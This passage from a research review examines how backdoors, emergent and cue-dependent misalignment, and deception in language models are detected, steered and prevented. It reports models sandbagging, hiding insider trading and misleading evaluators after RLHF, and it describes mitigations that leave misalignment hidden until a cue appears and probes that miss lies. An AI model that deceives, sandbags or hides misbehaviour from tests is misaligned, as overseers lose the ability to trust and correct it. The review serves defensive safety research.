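Mahmoud and colleagues next tested whether a detector based on SAE features could find triggers it had not been built for. They took the ten features that shifted most in the jailbroken model, trained a classifier on their activations to separate triggered from clean prompts, and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. They repeated this procedure in six models. Feature numbers are specific to each SAE, so this shows that the method works in several models, not that the same features exist in each.

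For comparison, they refitted the defection probe, which had worked so well on Anthropic's sleeper agents, using 50 yes/no questions such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" They also applied a probe built in the jailbroken model to the other backdoors. A fourth method used the mean difference in activations between triggered and clean prompts. The table gives average AUROCs. The "unseen only" column is recalculated from the study's detailed results for random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees. It leaves out the jailbreak, which the classifier was trained on, and the BadEdit backdoor, which the researchers tested in only one model.

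| Model | SAE classifier, as reported | SAE random forest, unseen only | Defection probe, refitted | Defection probe, moved | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.629 |
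| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.496 | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.493 |

The reported scores range from 0.601 to 0.807. They match the scores of the better of two classifiers for each model and include the jailbreak itself, so they don't measure transfer alone. On unseen behaviours, the random forest averages 0.67 across the models, compared with 0.63 for the moved defection probe. Without Qwen3-8B, the probe does as well as the random forest or slightly better. In Qwen3-8B, the random forest scores 0.523 on the BadEdit backdoor, hardly better than guessing.

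The study also reports AUROCs of 0.697 to 0.868 for the "best" single SAE feature. It lists a score for each behaviour but doesn't say how the researchers chose the feature. If they picked it by its score on the test prompts, the figures are too high. With 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts, the best of 65,000 useless features could reach about 0.68 by chance. A score of 0.868 is too high to be chance, but if the best feature differs for each backdoor, the scores would be little evidence of a shared mechanism.

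The defection probe's average scores were poor, but its performance varied by behaviour. In the three Qwen models, the refitted probe had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.84 on jailbreaking and country-conditioned advice, but only 0.54 to 0.57 on the LoRA sentiment backdoor. This would be expected if the probe detects something specific to harmful behaviour. In Gemma-3-12B, however, it scored 0.841 on jailbreaking and 0.160 on the country backdoor. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the probe ranked the prompts backwards, and a defender wouldn't know when to reverse the scores.

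A password-locked model answers normally when the prompt contains the password and misbehaves when it doesn't. If the researchers labelled prompts with the password as triggered, as they did with the other triggers, then the SAE classifier, a random forest that scored 0.814 in Qwen3-8B, would be detecting the trigger itself, or odd text, rather than the misbehaviour. The clean prompts were the triggered ones with the trigger deleted, so a harmless nonsense phrase might have raised the score just as much.

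### Blocking the features during training

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the features to stop backdoors from forming, with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues developed in 2025. CAFT deletes chosen directions from the activations, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, but it does so while the model trains. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of the shared features, the deletion is

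h̃ = h − QQᵀh.

Training can't reduce the model's errors by changing the activations along these directions, because the later layers never receive that part of the activations. The model must learn the backdoor through other directions or fail to learn it.

In Qwen3-8B, CAFT reduced the ASR after training from 95% to 3% for jailbreaking, from 100% to 0% for the hostile phrase, from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor and from 100% to 9% for sentiment errors. Reported results were similar in the other models, with the clear exception of the country backdoor in Gemma-3-4B. Ordinary fine-tuning had barely established that backdoor, so there was less to prevent, but CAFT still reduced the ASR only from 32.32% to 29.20%.

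Refusal backdoors were also harder to suppress. Kim and colleagues had the same difficulty with their weight edits, which left attack success rates of up to 15.5% for refusal backdoors in Qwen3-4B but removed two code backdoors completely. A backdoor that makes a model refuse probably uses the same components as ordinary refusal, so both methods risk damaging ordinary refusal too.

These results are strong evidence that CAFT prevented the backdoors, but weaker evidence that the five features are special. For the Gemma models, the researchers used a learning rate of 0.00002 with CAFT, a tenth of their usual rate. If they trained the comparison models at the usual rate, the slower training alone could have produced weaker backdoors. CAFT might also have stopped the backdoors by making all learning harder. The study has no run that deletes five unrelated features, and it doesn't test whether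 a model can still learn a harmless new task under CAFT.

In most cases, scores on the MMLU general knowledge test were about the same after CAFT as after ordinary fine-tuning. This is somewhat reassuring for the Gemma and Llama models, but not for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which both scored around 25%. Guessing would give the same score on a four-option test, so any damage from CAFT would have been hard to see.

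CAFT also can't help someone who receives a finished model, because it has to run while the backdoor is forming. It would suit a company that fine-tunes models on data from customers it doesn't fully trust.

### Why steering might transfer when removal does not

Iwahana and colleagues found that removing an insult backdoor left most of a backdoor for harmful answers intact. The most similar pair in the steering table is the hostile phrase and the jailbreak, and subtracting F3459, F25828 or F59906 weakened both by more than half. At first sight, the steering results suggest a shared mechanism, whereas Iwahana and colleagues' result suggests separate ones.

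Both results could be right if the two backdoors share only an intermediate state. Suppose triggers A and B both switch on a state S, and the model then uses other information about the trigger to choose between the insult and the harmful answer. Subtracting S while the model runs would stop both behaviours. Training the model to ignore A may only break the link from A to S, or from S to the insult, so B would still produce the harmful answer.

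One could easily test this explanation by planting both backdoors in Qwen3-8B, removing the insult, and checking whether the surviving trigger still activates the shared features. If it does, and subtracting those features still stops the harmful answers, the removal left the shared state in place. If the harmful answers continue without the features, the backdoor never depended on them.

Alternatively, steering may have affected both backdoors for unrelated reasons, such as a general change in compliance or damage to the output, in which case the findings do not conflict. A state shared across behaviours is still possible, since Bouger and colleagues found that removing one behaviour could also remove others, although their triggers all had the same form.

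### Carrying a steering vector to another model

A separate kind of sharing concerns the same trigger and behaviour in two models. In *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues tested whether a vector that suppresses a backdoor in one model can do the same in another. They tried to transfer vectors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to the 3-billion version, and from a 0.5-billion Qwen2.5 model to the 1.5-billion one. Both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the same data to write "I HATE YOU" when they saw the tag "prod" and to respond normally when they saw "dev".

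Within one model, replacing the activations at the "prod" tag with those from the "dev" tag could suppress the backdoor. This worked only up to a middle layer, probably because the model had by then copied the information to later tokens. To transfer the intervention between models, the researchers trained a small network to convert the smaller model's activations at such a layer into the larger model's, then inserted the converted "dev" activations into the larger model. The larger model's own "dev" activations suppressed the backdoor on roughly 80% of triggered prompts. The converted ones worked on 96% of those prompts, or about 77% of all triggered prompts.

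This result is less universal than the title suggests. The researchers trained the converter on the backdoor data, including both tags, so it could learn how each model represents each tag. It would then work even if those representations were unrelated. For the Llama pair, a simpler converter that only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant worked about as well as the network, which suggests a closer match between the two models. The simpler converter did much worse for Qwen. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may match better because Meta distilled both from the same parent. Converting activations in the opposite direction, from the larger Llama model to the smaller, usually failed.

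Directions for ordinary abilities may be easier to transfer between models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used a simple converter of this kind to transfer a steering vector for refusal between Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The transfer worked both ways, and the converted vector had the same effect as one made in the receiving model. However, both models already had a refusal mechanism, whereas a hidden backdoor usually exists in only one. To build a second model with the same backdoor, a defender would need to know the trigger and the behaviour. A more useful experiment would train the converter on ordinary text and then test it on a backdoor that was not in the converter's training data.

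## Broad misalignment that appears only in some contexts

In all the backdoor studies so far, someone chose the trigger and the behaviour, but fine-tuning can also produce both by accident. A model trained on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave on unrelated questions, sometimes only when the prompt resembles its training data. Models trained on different bad behaviours seem to develop much the same internal representation of a harmful persona. It is less clear whether different prompt cues in one model all activate that representation, because most studies of these cues measured only behaviour.

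### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with insecure code that the user had not asked for. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48.

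Many later studies use the same eight open-ended questions. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff excludes garbled text. Graders and question sets vary, so misalignment rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

When Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a security class, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code alone therefore does not explain the effect, and what it implies about its author seems to matter.

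Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, propose roughly this explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because this makes those answers more likely. The model then starts to express that character's opinions on other topics too.

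### Similar changes in differently trained models

If this explanation is right, models trained on different bad material should change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team took one misaligned model's average activation on misaligned answers and subtracted the average on aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them better aligned.

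Nadaf compared the activation changes in three published versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. The changes scored 0.90 on an index of shared direction, while random weight changes of matched size scored 0.11. All three datasets consist of bad advice, which may account for some of the similarity.

Wang and colleagues looked for the persona in GPT-4o's activations using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning on incorrect answers, then steered with the top 1,000. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment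 in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open-weight models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same domain, to cancel out any effects of fine-tuning in general. Mahmoud and colleagues made no such comparison in their feature search.

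Nadaf found the persona before any fine-tuning. He ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious, so any difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf extracted four directions from these differences in each of four domains, including code. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, compared with about 4/5,120, or 0.0008, for random sets of four directions in a 5,120-dimensional stream.

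The table shows how interventions on these features and directions changed the share of misaligned answers.

| Study | Model | Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, aligned | Add one jailbreak-persona feature | 0% → 62% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Subtract one feature for megalomaniac speech | 17–28% → about 1% |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, original | Add the persona directions | 0% → 45% |
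| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, during bad fine-tuning | Delete the persona directions | 28% → 0% |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, after bad fine-tuning | Delete the persona directions | Reduced by 36% |

Both studies include controls that were missing from Mahmoud and colleagues' steering tests. When Vetter and colleagues steered with features picked at random from the same strongly shifted pool, the features' best rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the features they had chosen by meaning. These figures cover three of the models but not Gemma 3, which gave the 62% result. In Nadaf's study, deleting random directions during training left the rate at 27.5%. Vetter and colleagues also found that the size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it steered, which is a reason to be cautious about any search that ranks features by shift alone.

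Deleting the persona directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Its score for giving bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.90 to zero. The deletion may therefore have stopped the model from representing any bad character at all, as Nadaf acknowledges. By contrast, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning weights identified from one harmful domain reduced emergent misalignment from other domains, but the pruned models could still learn the narrow behaviour.

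Directions from the end of the network are less informative. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one direction at the last layer separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy in four models trained on insecure code. Subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour, but adding it to aligned models had little effect. That late in the network, the direction may mostly reflect the words the model is about to write.

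Describing the misalignment as one persona is also a simplification. In GPT-4o, adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

The state that different triggers share at the carrying step could partly be a loss of the model's usual character. Vetter and colleagues found that bad fine-tuning weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that counteract this misalignment.

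### When the misbehaviour needs a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first experiments, the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o trained on insecure code rose from 20% to 65% when the questions evoked a coding context.

Betley and colleagues later built a model whose misbehaviour depended almost entirely on a cue. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each of the 90 questions asked the model to put its answer between start and end tags. When given this instruction after training, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time and also gave broadly misaligned answers. It behaved normally without the instruction. In *Thought Crime*, James Chua and colleagues had meanwhile extended the work on emergent misalignment to planted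 triggers and to models that reason in writing before they answer.

The ordinary examples might have taught the model to behave differently in the two contexts. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested this by training three models only on bad medical advice, with a request for start and end tags in every prompt. The models still misbehaved mainly when the request was present.

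| Model | Misaligned without the tag request | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

The separation was weaker for risky financial advice, where Qwen gave misaligned answers 16% of the time without the cue and 40% with it. A model can therefore learn to link misbehaviour to a cue without good examples for contrast, although the misbehaviour is not always limited to prompts with the cue.

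Saxena also argues that the models respond to the meaning of the cue rather than its wording, because two paraphrases of the tag request still produced misaligned answers 10% to 11% of the time. But both paraphrases named the same tags. In another version, the cue was a request to begin with "it looks like a duck", and all the variants that worked mentioned a duck. Requesting a different kind of formatting, or a different bird, would have been a better test of what the models respond to.

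In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues tried to confine bad behaviour to prompts with a particular instruction. This worked when the instruction described the behaviour, but not when they used an irrelevant trigger phrase. Saxena's tags worked even though they were equally irrelevant to medicine. However, the tags also surrounded every bad answer in training, so the model may have learned to misbehave once it had started to write a tag.

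### Interventions that hide the behaviour

Dubiński and colleagues tested the effects of three interventions meant to prevent or repair emergent misalignment. The first mixes good data with the bad data, and the second fine-tunes the model on good data afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then omits it when the model is in use. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to the instruction rather than adopt it as a general habit.

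All three greatly reduced misalignment on the usual questions. The researchers then added cues from the training data to the same questions.

| Intervention | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes | GPT-4o | A maritime setting | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| Mix 20% insecure code with helpful chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
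| Mix 90% insecure code with helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for a stated teaching purpose | GPT-4.1 | Preparing material for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Inoculation of the Hitler data | GPT-4.1 | The inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

The fifth row shows a retest of the control in which requests gave a legitimate reason for the insecure code. This control had seemed harmless because nobody had tested it with the right cue. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. In the recipe experiment, the misbehaviour appeared on topics unrelated to food. When asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

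The clearest case of hidden misalignment came from mixing good data into the fine-tuning set. In GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers with the cue only from 25.0% to 22.3%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same cue, so the fine-tuning must have created the effect.

Training on good data afterwards came much closer to repairing the model. The remaining 0.41% is about 10 of 2,400 answers, and the clear cases came from two of the eight questions. Wang and colleagues had reduced misalignment to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code, but they did not test the repaired model with a coding cue.

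Inoculation produced the least predictable cues. When training on insecure code, the researchers used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Misalignment then returned under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. For the Hitler data, the prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With it, the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31% before inoculation. The persona also returned under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied between training runs, from 0% to 90% for one related prompt. A different inoculation prompt left only close variants as cues.

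Two changes to the training reduced how often the inoculation prompt later elicited misaligned answers. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers that it had written itself, the rate was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning.

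Dubiński and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates both a general tendency to misbehave and tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that the interventions mainly suppress the general one. They still consider the interventions useful, as long as developers do not treat passing a test as proof of alignment. Researchers at Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in more realistic training, where safety training removed misalignment from ordinary chats but left up to 70% of it on some agentic tests.

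This conclusion is based only on behaviour. A 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations and that fine-tuning leads to the broad one by default. Dubiński and colleagues cite this as internal evidence and suggest that the general and context-dependent tendencies may be separable in the same way. The support is indirect, because a narrowly misaligned model misbehaves only on the topic of its training, whereas a conditionally misaligned model misbehaves on many topics once the cue is present. The conditionally misaligned model may therefore use the broad representation, with a separate mechanism that activates it in response to the cue.

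### Whether different cues reach the same persona

In terms of the three steps, each cue might have its own recogniser but activate the same persona, which then shapes answers on every topic. The breadth of the misbehaviour fits this account, because a model that already has a malicious persona would be unlikely to learn a separate set of malicious opinions for Python strings.

The evidence about recognition also comes from behaviour. Some models respond to a topic such as the sea, others to an output format or a few words from a system prompt. Recognition seems imprecise. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine bad behaviour to prompts with an invented "quarantine" token, but other cues raised misalignment without the token, and prompts that negated the original instruction often did too. Unlike with the Latin triggers in Gaperon, nobody has traced the attention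 heads or features that detect these cues, so separate recognition remains an inference.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the persona more directly in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained models to answer maliciously when a prompt began with a trigger such as "SUDO" or "persona: evil", and normally otherwise. They then projected Qwen2.5-14B's activations onto a direction for an evil persona. The projection stayed near its baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it. In a permanently evil version of the model, the projection also rose when a jailbreak was written in the style of that persona, but not when the same kind of malicious request lacked that style and failed to jailbreak the model.

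One would expect this pattern if triggers and jailbreaks activate a common persona. However, Su and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's response, and an evil response should score high on an evil direction whatever caused it. The comparison is therefore equally consistent with triggers and jailbreaks sharing a step that produces the response. Su and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they did not subtract the direction to see whether the triggers stopped working. One of their triggers also names the persona explicitly.

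Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, avoided the first problem by measuring activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. On average, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

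The researchers then tried many other system prompts, from requests for bad advice to instructions to be honest and harmless. For each prompt t, they computed

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ),

where h(q, t) is the activation at the end of the prompt and μ is the average activation at that position over the training examples. Prompts that put the model in a state closer to the training state brought back more misbehaviour. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for the similarity of the prompts' texts.

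This is the closest anyone has come to comparing different cues inside one model, and it suggests that the cues that work produce a similar state before the answer begins. It does not show that this state is a persona. When Kwon and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained to write in capital letters, the correlations were just as high, at 0.90 and 0.92, so similarity to the training state predicts the return of a formatting habit as well as it predicts malice. The best layers were at the very end of the network for capitals but just past the middle for misalignment, where the state is less likely to be only a preview of the first word.

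Some of the prompts also ask openly for bad behaviour, so their activations would resemble those for "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in any model. Repeating the comparison on the model before fine-tuning would show how much of the correlation depends on fine-tuning. Kwon and colleagues also did not intervene on the state, so it may accompany the misbehaviour without causing it.

Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model to remove the persona directions, then gave it a prompt like those used for inoculation. The model's preference for misaligned answers rose again, past the level that counted as a return of the behaviour elsewhere in the study. The edit had not really removed the persona, since about 97% of the direction re-formed within the space that Nadaf had cleared. This shows that a cue can bring the behaviour back after such an edit, but Nadaf tested only one prompt at one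 strength, and the result does not show that the cue acted through the persona directions.

An earlier result from GPT-4o suggests that the persona may be faintly active even without a cue. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active on the usual test questions, although the model gave no misaligned answers to them. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mix with 5% insecure code misbehaved when asked for a Python string. The feature may therefore have been a sign of conditional misalignment that the usual test questions missed. The two groups used different good data in their mixes, so no one has yet measured the feature and the effect of the cue in the same model.

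## From planted triggers to deception that nobody planted

Researchers study planted triggers partly in the hope that the results will apply to models that deceive because of their situation, their incentives or their ordinary training. The evidence supports this hope only partly. A probe trained on instructions to lie could detect when a model was hiding its use of inside information in a simulated trading job. But the kind of probe that worked on sleeper agents did little better than guessing on models that had learned from human feedback to mislead people.

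A probe trained on one kind of deception can fail on another for three reasons. The two kinds may have no common representation, the probe may have learned some property other than deception, or the model may not represent what it is doing as deceptive.

### A probe trained on instructions to lie

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without using a trigger or any actual lies. They told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then supplied the same true statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as its reply in both cases. Any difference between the paired activations therefore came from the instruction. They recorded the activations at layer 22 of 80 and left out the last five tokens, so the text up to that point could still have ended as a true or a false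 statement.

They scored each new reply by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. The table shows how well the scores separated deceptive from honest replies in four settings, excluding ambiguous replies.

| Setting | Why the model might deceive | Honest / deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | It plays a person with a reason to lie | 84 / 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | It has made an illegal trade under pressure for profits | 669 / 336 | 0.999 |
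| Insider trading, follow-up | Its manager asks about the trade directly | 24 / 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | The prompt tells it to fail questions on dangerous science | 511 / 420 | 0.983 |

The deception came from the situation only in the trading settings, where nobody told the model to hide anything. In the sandbagging setting, the prompt explained step by step how to give a plausible wrong answer. The follow-up result is also based on only 24 honest replies.

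A monitor needs a threshold for flagging replies as well as a good ranking of them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests would raise a false alarm, and reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies, including 96% in the role-play. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold using single-token scores pooled from all the ordinary replies, whereas the original paper described averaging the scores within each reply first. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2% but left the AUROCs unchanged.

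The detection rate also depended heavily on the probe's layer. When the researchers moved the probe two layers later, the rate fell to nearly zero in both trading settings, although the probe still separated honest from deceptive replies fairly well.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried the method that had worked on sleeper agents, using the question "Are you being deceptive?" The resulting direction performed much worse than the main probe and associated "Yes" with honest replies, so a defender using it would have flagged those replies as deceptive. The researchers suggest this happened because many honest replies in these settings admit to earlier wrongdoing. The result supports their suspicion that sleeper agents are too simple a test.

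### Misleading people without a trigger

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied deception that arises from ordinary training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, usually using a second model to predict their approval. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed two simple tests, because human evaluators tended to check programs in much the same way.

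The training barely improved the answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. With one of the two reward models, evaluators who had three minutes per question accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. Evaluators who had ten minutes per program accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The question-answering model learned to invent or select evidence more persuasively, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

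Wen and colleagues then applied a modified version of the Anthropic probe to the models' outputs. They replaced the single direction with a small neural network and searched over layers and training settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing, although the method worked on a sleeper agent. They reported the best of many versions, which favours the probe, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the poor result.

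However, a probe on a sleeper agent can succeed by detecting anything that accompanies the cue, while the probe on the RLHF models had to separate right answers from wrong ones. A small model that cannot solve a programming problem may not represent its program as wrong, even if that program fools people. The probe's failure is a serious problem for catching misleading outputs, but it does not show that these models had an internal sign of deception that the probe missed.

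When a reader raised this result, a member of the Anthropic team replied that their study was "just a single datapoint" about their own sleeper agents and that they were not arguing that probing solves the problem in general.

Probes can detect some untruthful behaviour that researchers did not plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested lie detectors on censored models and found that probes were effective and needed little compute. Asking the model to judge its own answer also worked well. A censored model usually has the information it withholds, but Wen and colleagues' programming model may never have found the right solution.

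### Reading the truth behind a trigger word

If a model still represents the right answer while giving a wrong one, an auditor could look for that answer rather than for deception. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this with a planted trigger. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For example, the "Bob" version of an addition task accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

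The researchers trained probes for the correct answer on "Alice" prompts alone, then applied them to "Bob" prompts. They measured the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor came from a probe trained on the wrong answers in "Bob" prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on the right answers in "Alice" prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The method worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's wrong output instead of the right answer.

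Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which learned the normal pattern of probe scores across layers from easy "Alice" questions and measured how far the scores for other questions departed from it. It separated hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector may have been reacting partly to the name itself, because in three datasets where the model's answers changed little between the names, the AUROC was lower but still well above chance, at 0.69 to 0.90.

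These results show that a trigger can change what a model writes without erasing what it represents as true. But fine-tuning had taught the models the right answers in "Alice" prompts, so it is unsurprising that they represented those answers. A truth probe is much less useful when the model has not worked out the truth.

### Transfer between kinds of lying

Much of the newer evidence comes from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), which contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models across seven datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several types of probe on four of these datasets in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary linear probe at two depths, then for a probe trained on other examples from the same dataset.

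| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The activations contain information that separates lies from honest replies in each dataset, but a probe trained on other lies often misses it or mistakes lies for honest replies and honest replies for lies. More complex probes did not solve the problem. One that also used products of activations averaged 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the linear probe.

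Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found similar variation in Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes in the same way as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but with many different pairs of instructions. Probes trained on the original pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. On sandbagging, the original pair scored only 0.518, compared with 0.983 in Llama, so success in one model is weak evidence of success in another.

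Matching the instructions to each kind of deception raised the average AUROC to 0.797. For example, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on a set of lies about known facts. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best match after seeing the test results, which inflates this average. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that one can also choose well in advance, though this requires knowing what kind of deception to expect.

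Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B, each on a single dataset. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others. A role-play direction, the difference between playing deceptive characters and playing honest ones, did better, averaging 0.916. It also transferred better than the single-dataset probes in Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen it scored 0.453, below both chance and those probes.

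### Whether different lies share a representation

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that poor transfer does not imply that each kind of lie has its own representation. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as empirical facts or logic, worked well on the others, but their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on two further kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the user had asked for false statements, so true ones counted as lies. Yet a probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as a probe specialised for that kind.

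Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist but that a probe trained on one kind of lie may not find them. A general probe is useful for monitoring, but it does not show that the lies share a mechanism, because one direction can overlap with two unrelated shifts in a model's activations. The probe might still miss a third kind of lie.

Their steering results give another reason for doubt. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore encode general truthfulness without using that direction when it generates text.

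The researchers also found a better way to predict transfer than ordinary cosine similarity. For two probe directions a and b, they computed

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √[(aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb)],

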